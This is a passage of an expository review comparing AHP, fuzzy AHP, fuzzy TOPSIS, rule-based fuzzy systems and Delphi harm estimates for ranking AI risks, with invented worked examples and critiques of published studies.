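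The consistency ratio is good for catching slips. If the expert in the worked example had typed 1/5 instead of 5 for severity over irreversibility, the ratio would have jumped from 0.03 to about 1.6, worse than the average for random answers. An analyst would notice and ask the expert to check. A rating form has no such check, so an analyst could miss a 1 typed instead of a 5.

The consistency check is much more lenient about smaller contradictions. With the other two answers fixed at 3, the expert could have given any whole number from 4 to 9 for severity over irreversibility and stayed within the limit. An answer of 3 would have narrowly failed, with a ratio of 0.12. Severity's weight would be 0.61 with an answer of 4 and 0.69 with an answer of 9.

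The limit of 0.10 is a convention, and researchers have proposed several other measures. Garuti (2018), in *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP*, defends Saaty's index against its critics. Saaty did not apply the limit strictly. In the house example, the family's comparisons of the eight criteria had a ratio of 0.169, and their comparisons of the houses had ratios above 0.10 on four of those criteria. He still calculated the ranking from these judgments, and the family bought the house that came first.

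A more basic limitation is that the ratio measures only how consistent an expert's answers are with one another. Suppose a second invented expert thinks likelihood is 3 times as important as severity, severity is 3 times as important as irreversibility, and likelihood is 9 times as important as irreversibility. These answers are perfectly consistent, so the ratio is 0. The weights are 0.692 for likelihood, 0.231 for severity and 0.077 for irreversibility, and the invented table now gives fraud 4.08, privacy 3.77, overreliance 3.46 and weapons 2.23. The risk that came first for one expert comes last for the other, and the expert with the lower ratio may still have the worse judgment. A low ratio is therefore no evidence that the weights are right, though a high one is a good reason to go back to the expert with questions.

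### Pooling a panel

An analyst can pool several experts' judgments by combining their matrices cell by cell and deriving a single set of weights, which AHP users call priorities, from the combined matrix. Alternatively, the analyst can derive each expert's weights separately and then average them.

Combining experts' judgments requires the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose one expert judges severity 5 times as important as likelihood and another judges it 1/5 as important. The ordinary mean is 2.6 whether severity is compared to likelihood or likelihood to severity, so each criterion would outweigh the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

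Critics object that when judgments are inconsistent, combining them in this way can rank one item above another even though every expert's own answers produced the opposite order. Saaty and colleagues reply that if the members agreed to use the geometric mean, the result is as valid as that of any other procedure. This is a weak defence for a public ranking of risks, because an organisation would struggle to explain why it had published the reverse of what all its experts concluded. Averaging the experts' weights avoids the problem, because if every expert's weights put severity above likelihood, any average of them will too.

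Combining judgments can also hide disagreement between experts. If an analyst combines the two invented experts' matrices, the consistency ratio is 0.008, lower than the first expert's 0.03, even though the two disagree about which criterion matters most. The combined weights are 0.43 for severity, 0.47 for likelihood and 0.10 for irreversibility. They put privacy first in the invented table, with a score of 3.57, although neither expert had put it first. Averaging the experts' weights produces the same order, but the analyst then has to calculate each expert's weights and can publish them next to the average.

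### Attacks on machine-learning systems

An early use of AHP on AI risks came from computer security. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) wanted a severity score for attacks on machine-learning systems, similar to the CVSS scores security teams give to ordinary software flaws. They wrote that they chose AHP because comparing criteria in pairs gives a more accurate ranking than considering many at once. They cite the same work for that claim as for AHP itself.

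The hierarchy had four main categories: what the attacker needs, what the attack damages, how complex it is, and how well it performs. The first category was split into access and knowledge, and each of these was split again into data and model. Eight experts in security and machine learning filled in a questionnaire that compared only attributes at the same level. A typical question asked which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much. This question is better defined than asking which of two things is more important, because an expert can answer it from experience of real systems.

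The questionnaire calculated each expert's consistency ratio during the exercise, and any expert whose ratio exceeded 0.1 had to revise. By the end, all eight were below the limit at every level. This follows Saaty's advice, but it makes the final ratios uninformative, because nobody could finish with a ratio above 0.1. An expert might have reconsidered a hasty answer or just changed numbers until the warning disappeared.

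Bitton and colleagues then tested whether the experts agreed with one another. They used Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several people rank the same items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The result was 0.75, and they treat anything above 0.6 as strong. With eight experts, a W of 0.75 means the average correlation between two experts' rankings is about 0.71. This is more reassuring than eight low consistency ratios, because people who answer separately and carelessly would be unlikely to agree so well, although specialists from the same field can still share a mistake.

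The attacker's requirements had more weight in the final score than the attack's impact or success rate, so the attacks rated most severe were those an outsider could carry out with little access. Attacks that corrupt a model's training data scored fairly low despite their impact, because the attacker must be able to alter that data. This judgment suits a company that trains on its own records better than one that trains on text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

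The severity score is also lower for attacks that are harder to carry out. Much of what it measures would come under likelihood in the invented table. A reader who took the score as a measure of harm alone would wrongly conclude that the experts considered corrupted training data a minor problem.

### Six challenges and four chatbots

Srdjevic (2025), in *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, applied pairwise comparison to broader concerns. He compiled six challenges from ChatGPT's suggestions, online sources, publications and consultations with academics, then sent a questionnaire to 52 people on his own email list, most of them academic colleagues in 15 countries. Their fields included engineering, economics and telecommunications. All had some familiarity with AI, but he did not require expertise in its risks. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, required either two years in a relevant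 role or at least three substantive research contributions.

Forty-four people each returned a questionnaire with 15 comparisons. Srdjevic excluded six whose answers were severely inconsistent and took the geometric mean of the other 38 people's weights. He put the same questions to four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI, which was then close to launch.

| Challenge | Rank among humans | Rank among chatbots |
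|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical and moral considerations | 2 | 3 |
| Regulation and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Economic disruption | 4 | 2 |
| Social and cultural resistance | 5 | 5 |
| Resource and infrastructure limitations | 6 | 4 |

Humans gave privacy and ethics together 48.5% of the weight, governance 17.1%, economic disruption 16.6%, resistance 9.3% and resources 8.5%. The chatbots concentrated their weight more heavily, giving 67% to privacy and economic disruption combined and only 11.9% to governance and resistance combined. In the paper's results, humans ranked resource limitations last and the chatbots ranked governance last, although its abstract states that both groups considered social and cultural resistance the least important.

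The study used only part of AHP. Respondents filled in one matrix with no criteria, so each person had to decide whether "important" meant harmful, likely or urgent. Two people who agreed on every fact about privacy and economic disruption could still give opposite answers. The matrix also mixed possible harms from AI, such as economic disruption, with cultural resistance and scarce computing resources, which are mainly obstacles to adopting it. Respondents may have ranked those two low because they didn't see them as dangers. The instructions were also inconsistent, since one example translated "strongly more important" as a 5 and the next translated it as a 7.

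Researchers apply the consistency limit flexibly. The 38 people had an average ratio of 0.093, which Srdjevic calls satisfactory, but 14 of them exceeded the limit of 0.10, and two had ratios of about 0.26. Applying the limit strictly would have removed 20 of the 44 respondents, which could have biased the result in another way if people who find the comparisons hard also hold different views.

One respondent had a consistency ratio of exactly 0, the best in the study, because they answered "equal" to all 15 questions. Someone rushing through the questions could have produced the same matrix, but this respondent reasoned that any challenge society left unmanaged could build up into a critical threat, so all six were equally important. This is a coherent objection to ranking the challenges at all.

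Published AHP rankings of AI risks seem to be rare. None appears to use the best-worst method, a newer relative of AHP in which experts compare only the most and least important items with all the others. This takes nine comparisons instead of 15 for six items, and 45 instead of 276 for 24, so it would suit long lists of AI risks better.

### Language models as judges

AHP is laborious, so several researchers have given the work to language models. *Doc2AHP* (2026) describes a system that builds AHP models from documents, which experts traditionally have to read and organise by hand. The system reportedly produces more complete structures and more accurate results than a language model that generates the answer directly.

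Svoboda (2025), in *Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, replaced the human experts with GPT-4. Seven invented personas, coordinated by an eighth, ranked five defences for a corporate data centre against social engineering, in which an attacker deceives staff to get access. The personas proposed seven criteria with three sub-criteria each, compared everything in pairs, and ranked staff training first. The combined matrix for the main criteria had a consistency ratio of 0.016. Svoboda put the cost at about $4, compared with roughly $700 for seven human experts.

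The saving may be larger than he estimates, because careful people would need more time than he allows. His design requires 252 comparisons from each expert, and he bases his figure for a human panel on an hour and a half per person, or about 21 seconds per comparison. A cheap panel also makes it practical to repeat an analysis with different criteria or instructions and see whether the result changes.

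The consistency ratio is much weaker evidence in its favour. Svoboda combined the personas' judgments with the geometric mean, which tends to smooth out individual contradictions. The largest number in the combined matrix is also only about 3. Judgments close to 1 leave little room for contradiction, as the respondent who answered "equal" throughout showed.

The weights themselves are open to doubt. The only goal was to resist social engineering, yet the personas gave the most weight, 0.264, to service level agreements, the contract terms that set a supplier's standard of performance. They gave less than half as much to awareness of social engineering. There may be a good argument for this order, but a human panel that produced it would have to defend it, and a reader can't tell from a ratio of 0.016 that it needs explaining.

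Svoboda also left out one persona at a time, and training stayed first in the ranking. This is weaker evidence than it would be with human experts, where it would show that the result did not depend on any one person's opinion. All seven personas run on one model and probably share its blind spots, so their agreement is closer to one expert answering seven times. Svoboda acknowledges that no human panel worked through the same hierarchy and recommends that later studies include one. Srdjevic's study did include human respondents. The chatbots in it were more consistent than the people, with an average consistency ratio of 0.061 against 0.093, but they ranked governance last, while the people ranked it third. Srdjevic's chatbots date from 2024 and Svoboda's from early 2025, so newer models might answer differently.

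*Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak, 2025) suggests a narrower role for the language model. It describes AHP as a human-centred method and uses the model to help people make their own judgments more consistent. A model can usefully point out that two of an expert's answers imply a 9 where the third answer was 5, and ask the expert which of the three to reconsider. It could also estimate facts, such as which of two kinds of access is harder to obtain, and researchers could check those estimates against recorded attacks. They could not check a weight for severity over likelihood in this way, because it expresses how much the organisation or the public is willing to sacrifice on one criterion to gain on the other.

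## The case for fuzzy scores and weights

Weighted scoring and AHP both ask experts for exact numbers, but advocates of fuzzy methods think experts seldom have them. An expert who calls fraud "likely", or severity "somewhat more important" than likelihood, has a range of values in mind, and recording a single 4 or 3 loses the rest of that range. Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren (2025) make this argument about AHP in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making*. In the usual version, an expert must pick one number from 1 to 9. In theirs, an expert can also answer "at least medium importance" or give a range between two levels, which helps when they can't decide how much more one criterion matters than another.

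False precision does more damage once a formula multiplies the numbers. Two engineers with the same opinion of a fault might write 6 and 7 for its severity. If both give it 8 for occurrence and detection, its risk priority number is 384 on one form and 448 on the other, and several other faults could have scores between those two.

### Fuzzy numbers

A fuzzy number records a judgment as a range in which some values fit better than others. Its membership function gives each value a degree of fit, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a complete fit. The most common kind is the triangular fuzzy number, written (l, m, u). Membership climbs in a straight line from 0 at the lower limit l to 1 at the middle value m, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the upper limit u:

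membership of x = (x − l) ÷ (m − l), for x between l and m

membership of x = (u − x) ÷ (u − m), for x between m and u

"About 3, between 2 and 4" is therefore (2, 3, 4), and 2.5 has a membership of 0.5 in it.

Analysts usually let experts answer in words, then use a table to convert the words into numbers. *Analysis of risks related to the use of artificial intelligence* (Duran, 2026) defines "low" as (1, 3, 5), "medium" as (3, 5, 7), "high" as (5, 7, 9) and "very high" as (7, 9, 10). Neighbouring words overlap, so a value of 6 is half medium and half high, whereas an ordinary scale would have to classify it as one or the other.

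To add or multiply two triangular numbers, analysts combine the lower limits, the middles and the upper limits separately. The true product has slightly curved sides, but most analysts ignore this. Division swaps the divisor's lower and upper limits, because the smallest result comes from dividing the first number's lower limit by the second's upper limit.

The results are still ranges, and overlapping ranges have no obvious order. Defuzzification turns each one into a single number. The usual choice is the centroid, the triangle's centre of gravity:

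centroid = (l + m + u) ÷ 3

The centroid of (2, 3, 4) is 3, the same number the expert would have given on an ordinary form. An expert who thinks the answer is 3 but could be much higher might give (3, 3, 9), which has a centroid of 5. For a single judgment, the centroid therefore differs from the expert's best guess only if the range is lopsided.

### Vague words and uncertain events

Fuzzy numbers represent vagueness, which is a different problem from uncertainty about the world. Suppose a company knows that a privacy breach exposed exactly 40,000 customers. Its staff may still hesitate over whether to call the breach "widespread". By contrast, whether an AI-enabled attack will kill more than a million people before 2040 is a precise question, but nobody knows the answer. A membership of 0.7 in "widespread" describes how well the word fits the breach. It isn't a 70% chance of anything,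 and a better investigation of the breach wouldn't change it.

Writers on AI risk often confuse vagueness with uncertainty about events. Alshehhi and colleagues recommend fuzzy analysis for AI partly because AI systems can behave erratically and unexpectedly, but probability is the natural tool for that kind of uncertainty. A simpler way to deal with vagueness is to define the words, as the Delphi study did for its severity levels.

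Disagreement between experts is a separate issue, and a fuzzy average can hide it completely. With Duran's table, seven answers of "low" and seven of "high" average to (3, 5, 7), the same as fourteen answers of "medium". In his own data, answers on how often algorithmic bias occurs ranged from "very low" to "very high", yet their average was (3.79, 5.71, 7.57), slightly narrower than a single "medium". The width comes from the translation table and gives almost no information about the panel.

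Aksoy and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting experts choose their own ranges. Seven experts compared the importance of fairness and robustness on a scale from 0 to 6. Their lower limits averaged 2.86 and their upper limits 5.00, and the width of this average range shows how much they hesitated. The calculation later uses only the midpoints of such ranges.

### The worked matrix with wider judgments

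Fuzzy AHP uses fuzzy numbers in the table of pairwise comparisons. Şimşek and Kirişçi (2023), in *A New Risk Assessment Method for Autonomous Vehicle Driving Systems*, trace the idea to 1983 and credit Buckley with a 1985 version based on the geometric mean.

Suppose each of the invented expert's judgments in the AHP example widens by one step either way. The 3s (severity over likelihood, and likelihood over irreversibility) become (2, 3, 4), and the 5 (severity over irreversibility) becomes (4, 5, 6). Their reciprocals are (1/4, 1/3, 1/2) and (1/6, 1/5, 1/4).

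Buckley's method uses row products, as the AHP example did, but calculates them separately for the lower limits, the middles and the upper limits. The products for severity are 1 × 2 × 4 = 8, 1 × 3 × 5 = 15 and 1 × 4 × 6 = 24, and their cube roots are 2.00, 2.47 and 2.88. The roots are (0.79, 1.00, 1.26) for likelihood and (0.35, 0.41, 0.50) for irreversibility. The three sets of roots sum to (3.14, 3.87, 4.64). Dividing each set by these totals gives the fuzzy weights, with lower limits divided by the upper total and upper limits by the lower total. Severity's lower limit, for example, is 2.00 ÷ 4.64, or 0.43. The final weights are the centroids of the fuzzy weights, rescaled to sum to 1.

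| Invented judgments | Fuzzy weight | Centroid | Final weight | Ordinary AHP weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | (0.43, 0.64, 0.92) | 0.662 | 0.629 | 0.637 |
| Likelihood | (0.17, 0.26, 0.40) | 0.277 | 0.263 | 0.258 |
| Irreversibility | (0.07, 0.10, 0.16) | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.105 |

Every weight changes by less than 0.01. In the invented table, weapons and cyberattacks now score 3.95, loss of privacy 3.37, fraud 2.79 and overreliance 2.63. Each total is within about 0.02 of the ordinary AHP result.

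The widths of the fuzzy weights are more interesting than their centres, but Buckley's method exaggerates them. It gets severity's upper limit of 0.92 by dividing severity's highest root by a total that contains its lowest root, although severity can't be at both ends of its range at once. If the three judgments vary freely within their limits and the weights are recalculated each time, severity's weight runs only from 0.55 to 0.70. Weapons stays ahead of privacy in every combination, although its lead can shrink from 0.6 to 0.17. Defuzzification discards this information, which an organisation could use.

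### The dispute over fuzzy AHP

Saaty rejected fuzzy AHP, arguing with Tran in 2007 that judgments on the 1 to 9 scale are already approximate and that making them fuzzy does not make the result more valid. An expert who answers 3 is not claiming that 2.9 would be wrong, and the redundant comparisons in AHP already help to even out small errors. The worked matrix gives limited support to this argument, since widening every judgment barely changed the weights.

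A defender can reply that the example widened every judgment evenly, while real hesitation is often lopsided. An expert who answers "at least 5" has left the upper end open, and an ordinary form would not record that. This is a good reason to let experts set their own ranges, but it doesn't support the more common practice of using a table to give every answer the same width.

A more damaging objection concerns extent analysis, a popular form of fuzzy AHP that Chang introduced in the 1990s. It divides the sum of each row of the fuzzy matrix by the grand total, which in the worked example gives (0.38, 0.61, 0.94) for severity, (0.18, 0.29, 0.47) for likelihood and (0.08, 0.10, 0.15) for irreversibility. It then calculates the degree of possibility that each criterion is at least as important as each of the others. If the middle of a criterion's triangle lies below the middle of another's,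 that degree is the height at which the two triangles cross. A criterion's weight is its lowest degree of possibility, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.

Severity has the highest middle value, so its degree is 1. Likelihood's triangle crosses severity's at a height of 0.22, so its degree is 0.22. Irreversibility's triangle ends at 0.15, before either of the others begins, so its degree is 0. The final weights are 0.82, 0.18 and 0. The expert thought irreversibility deserved about a tenth of the weight, but Chang's method gives it none, so two risks that differed only in whether anyone could undo the harm would tie.

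Wang, Luo and Hua pointed out in 2008 that Chang's extent analysis can give zero weight to criteria that matter. A fuzzy method ought to approach ordinary AHP as the fuzziness disappears, but this one moves away from it. If the same expert gave exact answers, the three triangles would shrink to points that never overlap, and severity would receive all the weight. Buckley's method doesn't share this fault. An analyst who wants fuzzy weights for AI risks should avoid Chang's method, and a reader who finds a weight of exactly zero in a published ranking should check whether the analyst used extent analysis.

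Zhü complained in 2014 that fuzzy AHP has no generally accepted way to rank fuzzy numbers and no way to check its results. The fuzzy number (3, 4, 8) ranks above (1, 5, 6) by centroid (5 against 4) but below it by middle value (4 against 5). An analyst can deal with this by trying several ranking rules and reporting whether the order changes. The second complaint is harder to answer. Şimşek and Kirişçi, for example, check their experts' consistency by converting the fuzzy judgments back to ordinary numbers and using Saaty's procedure.

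Aksoy and colleagues defend their variety of fuzzy AHP by saying that researchers have used it often and that it has proven as valid as traditional AHP. Frequent use is weak evidence, and equal validity is little reason to choose a method that takes more work. Their stronger point is that it lets experts answer in the way they think. This may make the questions easier to answer, but it need not produce better weights.

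Some researchers have responded with fuzzy sets that give experts a still wider range of possible scores. Intuitionistic fuzzy sets record a degree of support and a degree of opposition, which may add up to at most 1. Pythagorean fuzzy sets apply that limit to the squares of the two degrees, and Fermatean fuzzy sets apply it to the cubes. Of the three, only a Fermatean set allows support of 0.9 and opposition of 0.6, because the squares add up to 1.17 and the cubes to 0.945. Şimşek and Kirişçi, who used Fermatean sets to assess the risks of autonomous vehicles, say that these sets express ambiguity better than the earlier kinds. But their method also translates words into degrees with a fixed table, so an expert who only picks a word gains nothing from the wider range.

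### Fuzzy TOPSIS

TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, ranks items by their distance from two imaginary extremes. Analysts designed it for choosing the best option, so one extreme is an ideal option and the other is the worst case. When the aim is to find the risk that most needs attention, the "ideal" is an imaginary risk with the top score on every criterion, and the opposite extreme has the lowest score on every criterion. An item's closeness is

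closeness = distance from the lowest extreme ÷ (distance from the lowest extreme + distance from the top extreme)

To find a distance, the analyst multiplies the gap on each criterion by the criterion's weight, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. With the final weights from the worked matrix, the closeness values in the invented table are 0.71 for weapons, 0.54 for privacy, 0.39 for fraud and 0.35 for overreliance. The additive score gives the same order.

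In fuzzy TOPSIS, the scores and often the weights are fuzzy numbers, and the distance between two triangles depends on the gaps between their lower limits, middles and upper limits. If every score in the invented table, and both extremes, widen by one step either way, all three gaps are equal and the closeness values don't change. Again, the fuzziness matters only if some judgments are wider or more lopsided than others. TOPSIS is also sensitive to which risks are on the list when analysts take the extremes from it, because removing a risk can move an extreme and change the other risks' distances from it.

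### Rules in place of arithmetic

Many fuzzy risk studies use if-then rules instead of fuzzy arithmetic. In the usual version, named after Ebrahim Mamdani, software first calculates how well each score fits each word, such as "high". If occurrence is "high" to degree 0.5 and severity is "high" to degree 0.8, the rule "if both are high, the priority is high" applies to degree 0.5, the lower of the two. The software cuts off the triangle for "high priority" at that height, overlays the results of the other rules that apply, and takes the centre of the combined area as the priority score.

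Rules can express judgments that no weighted sum can, such as the reversal in the benefits example. One rule could give priority to hard-to-detect faults when the agency can remedy the harm with a refund, and another could give priority to widespread faults when nobody can undo the harm. This flexibility is probably the best technical argument for fuzzy systems in risk ranking, but it has little to do with vagueness, because exact if-then rules could express the same judgments.

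The drawback is that someone has to write the rules, and five criteria with five levels each have 3,125 combinations. Whoever writes the rules decides how much severity matters relative to likelihood, just as someone choosing weights does, but readers will find that decision much harder to see in thousands of rules than in five weights.

### Procurement in the United Arab Emirates

The 2023 study by Alshehhi and colleagues is dated but still useful because it compares fuzzy and ordinary risk priority numbers for the same data. The researchers received 22 responses from public-sector experts who knew the process of buying AI, and discarded seven as incomplete or unserious. They averaged the remaining fifteen experts' scores for eleven risks, then fed the averages into a system of 1,000 rules, one for every combination of three scores from 1 to 10. Averaging first removed any disagreement between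 the experts before the fuzzy calculation.

| Risk | Ordinary rank | Fuzzy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 1 | 1 |
| Integration with existing systems | 2 | 2 |
| Ethical | 3 | 4 |
| System malfunction | 4 | 3 |
| Legal | 5 | 7 |
| Miscommunication | 6 | 5 |
| Skills | 7 | 9 |
| Vendor | 8 | 6 |
| Financial | 9 (tied) | 8 |
| Time frame | 9 (tied) | 10 (tied) |
| Environmental | 11 | 10 (tied) |

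The same four risks rank highest whether the numbers are fuzzy or ordinary. No risk moves more than two places, and some moves result from very small differences. Legal risk ranks below vendor risk because its fuzzy number is 531 and vendor risk's is 532, although legal risk's ordinary number is about a fifth higher. The fuzzy system broke the tie between financial and time-frame risk but created one between time-frame and environmental risk.

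Alshehhi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy numbers are more realistic, but their example can't show which method is closer to the truth because they classify the same failure in three different ways. The failure has scores of 10, 6 and 6, whose ordinary product is 360. They place it in the ninth of ten output classes ("high") in one passage and in the seventh ("high medium") in another. In their table of classes, 360 falls between the third and the fourth ("low" and "high low").

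### Production planning in Turkey

Duran asked fourteen academics about nine risks of using AI to plan and control factory production. Each academic rated in words the occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection of every risk. He translated the words into triangular fuzzy numbers, averaged them, and multiplied the three averages. Cybersecurity, for example, received (4.57, 6.57, 8.43) for occurrence, (5.86, 7.86, 9.36) for severity and (2.86, 4.86, 6.86) for difficulty of detection. The product is about (76.5, 250.8, 540.8), and its centroid is 289.4.

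Cybersecurity ranked first, followed by lack of explainability (233.8) and algorithmic bias (224.8). Integration with existing systems ranked last (123.0). Ranking the nine risks by their middle values alone gives the same order, so the lower and upper limits did not affect the ranking.

The ranges of all nine fuzzy numbers overlap, which would undermine the ranking if their limits were taken seriously. Integration's fuzzy number, for example, runs from 14.4 to 267.6, so its upper limit is above the middle value for cybersecurity. Duran nevertheless finds a clear ranking in three tiers. He also takes the relatively wide range for integration as a sign that the participants disagreed about it, but an average of table entries can't show that. He reports no test of how stable the order is, and leaves comparison with other methods to later research.

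### Generative AI in British construction

The construction study has the largest panel of the group and the least convincing calculation. For their preprint *An Analytical Framework for Evaluating Generative Intelligence Risks in Sustainable Construction*, Mohamed, Al-Mhdawi and colleagues surveyed 80 construction professionals in the UK about 30 risks of using generative AI to manage project risks. Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as its effect on cost, its frequency and the availability of expertise. A chain of six fuzzy systems with 550 rules combined the average ratings into one score per risk. Human error scored highest at 3.64, followed by unavailable data at 3.63 and insufficient training at 3.61.

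For 21 of the 30 risks, the final score equals the average rating for availability of expertise to two decimal places, so the model adds little to that one rating. The criterion enters the model twice, under probability and detectability, but this alone wouldn't explain why the other ten criteria seem to count for so little. Respondents rated inaccurate or incomplete data higher than unclear responsibility on all ten, including all five kinds of impact. Unclear responsibility still ranked one place higher because its rating for expertise was 3.55, against 3.52 for inaccurate or incomplete data.

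The printed rules appear to contain an error. Under one rule, the overall risk is medium when impact and probability are very low and detectability is low. Under another, it is only low when probability and detectability are each one level higher. The study's formula multiplies the three inputs, so raising two of them should never lower the result. Mohamed and colleagues adapted their rules from earlier models of construction risk, including models of cost overruns and oil and gas projects. Alshehhi and colleagues, by contrast, checked that a higher input never lowers their system's output.

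Mohamed and colleagues also tested the model by changing each input by 10% in either direction. Scores moved by 6% to 6.5% and the order stayed the same, which they took as evidence of stability. But a 6% fall in the score for human error alone would lower it from 3.64 to about 3.42 and move it from first place to roughly fifteenth. The order could have stayed the same only if the changes affected all the risks in much the same way, and changes like that would leave almost any ranking intact.

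### Who was on the panels

The experts on these panels mostly know an industry rather than AI. Those in the Emirates knew procurement. Duran found his academics by filtering a national database for production planning. He preferred them to factory staff because industrial use of AI in Turkey is at an early stage, and practitioners would have judged the particular tools they used. In the construction survey, 62% of respondents were project managers, and 41% called themselves beginners with generative AI, although the researchers had aimed to recruit people proficient in it.

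Industry knowledge suits some of the questions better than others. A project manager can judge what a two-month delay would cost better than a machine-learning researcher can, but is less well placed to say how hard it is to notice that a model has learned a bias from old data. None of the three studies gave different questions to different experts, so a panel's guesses counted as much as judgments based on its experience.

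Aksoy and colleagues ranked AI models rather than risks. They chose seven computer scientists and statisticians with experience in areas such as language-model development and alignment. The experts gave fairness the most weight and explainability the least, then scored seven models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4o came first. It stayed first in eleven further tests, in which the researchers gave each of the five criteria in turn 99% or 90% of the weight and finally weighted them all equally. To win all these tests, GPT-4o must have had the highest average score on every criterion, or tied for it. No set of weights could then have put another model ahead, so the fuzzy calculation did not affect which model won.

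Hsiao, Ali and colleagues (2026) also rank AI systems in *Hallucination risk and trustworthiness of generative AI systems*. They compare Gemini, Copilot, LLaMA, Claude and ChatGPT on hallucination risk (the risk that a system presents false statements as fact), data privacy, explainability, reliability and bias control. They use fuzzy sets in which each item has several degrees of membership, each expressed as a range. They then use a method called MABAC to rank the systems by their distance from a border that represents average performance on each criterion. The approach could in principle rank risks instead, but an organisation can't use a finding about which chatbot is most trustworthy to decide whether hallucination deserves more attention than fraud.

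### What a "realistic" ranking would have to match

A researcher needs evidence from outside both methods to show that one ranking is more realistic than the other. Alshehhi and colleagues showed their fuzzy ranking to a focus group of government experts, and most of them agreed with it. The researchers do not report asking the group to choose between the two rankings without knowing which was which. Both rankings had the same four risks at the top, so a group that approved of one would probably have approved of the other.

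Duran also says that the fuzzy approach gives more realistic ratings, but he did not compare his list with one made without fuzzy scores or with records of failures. He cites a study of a hospital sterilisation unit that found fuzzy methods more sensitive. A more sensitive method can separate risks that a cruder one leaves tied, but it may put them in the wrong order. Mohamed and colleagues relied on a follow-up focus group to check their results. Hsiao and colleagues compare their technique with existing ones, which can show whether the methods agree but not whether any of them is right.

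Better tests exist for at least some of these claims. Researchers could check a language model's answers to measure how often it states falsehoods, then see whether fuzzy or ordinary scores come closer to the measured order. A procurement agency could record which risks caused losses over two years and compare both rankings with the record. The simplest test would repeat Saaty's demonstration with drinks, where the right answers are known. Half the participants would give single numbers and half would give ranges, and researchers would compare each group's weights with the official figures.

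## The case for estimating harm instead of weighting criteria

Advocates of direct estimates want experts to forecast defined harms. Such forecasts are easier to test than a rating of "high", which no later event can show to be wrong. If experts say there is a 10% chance that AI-enabled fraud will cost more than $100 billion by 2030, and make many similar forecasts, researchers can eventually compare the stated chances with what happened.

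### Severity and likelihood as one quantity

One problem with weighted scoring is that the weights can be hard to interpret. In the AHP example, the invented expert judged severity to be three times as important as likelihood. But the expected harm from an attack is its likelihood multiplied by its severity, so halving either one halves the expected harm, whatever the value of the other.

Cox's objection about uncertain consequences applies too, since a power cut might last an hour or a month. An expert who has to give one score must decide which outcome to imagine, and it is then unclear whether the likelihood score refers to that outcome or to any power cut at all. Experts can avoid both problems by dividing 100% between several defined levels of harm. If the levels have probabilities p₁ to p₅, and h₁ to h₅ are the amounts of harm they stand for, then

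expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p₅h₅

Suppose experts did this for the four risks in the invented table, and the levels stand for losses of $0, $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion.

| Risk (invented probabilities) | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 10% | $10.1 billion |
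| Loss of privacy | 10% | 20% | 45% | 22% | 3% | $3.2 billion |
| Fraud | 0% | 30% | 50% | 19% | 1% | $1.2 billion |
| Overreliance | 10% | 40% | 40% | 9% | 1% | $1.1 billion |

Weapons ranks first even though its most probable outcome is negligible harm. No one had to decide how much weight to give likelihood relative to severity. The catastrophic level accounts for more than four fifths of the expected loss in every row, so the ranking depends mostly on that column.

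Estimating harm still requires value judgments, but only about how bad each harm is. Someone who thinks that one disaster costing $100 billion is worse than a hundred costing $1 billion each can assign catastrophes a higher harm value. People can debate that judgment directly, which is harder to do with a weight of 0.4 for severity.

### The Delphi study

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the main example of this approach. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels to describe the harm they expected over the next five years.

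Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments would continue as they were and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

A rubric described every level in ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy around the world. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

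| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | Probability with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 10% or less |

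"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means the pressure that a race puts on companies and states to release unsafe systems. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the panel at random many times and recalculating the average each time. An interval shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but a mistake shared by all of them would not widen it.

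### Why the two measures disagree

The top five risks differ by only 0.05 points in mean severity, but their probabilities of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. Competitive dynamics ties for first place on mean severity but ranks fourth of the five on probability of catastrophe. Although AI misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals, is not in the top five on mean severity, its probability of catastrophe is about 17%, well above that of false information.

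The measures differ because a mean treats the levels as evenly spaced. Moving ten percentage points from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean by 0.1, which is twice the gap between first and fifth place. Moving ten points from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises it by the same amount. In the rubric's financial column, the first move replaces a loss below $10,000 with one of at most $1 million, while the second replaces a loss of at most $10 billion with one of at least $100 billion.

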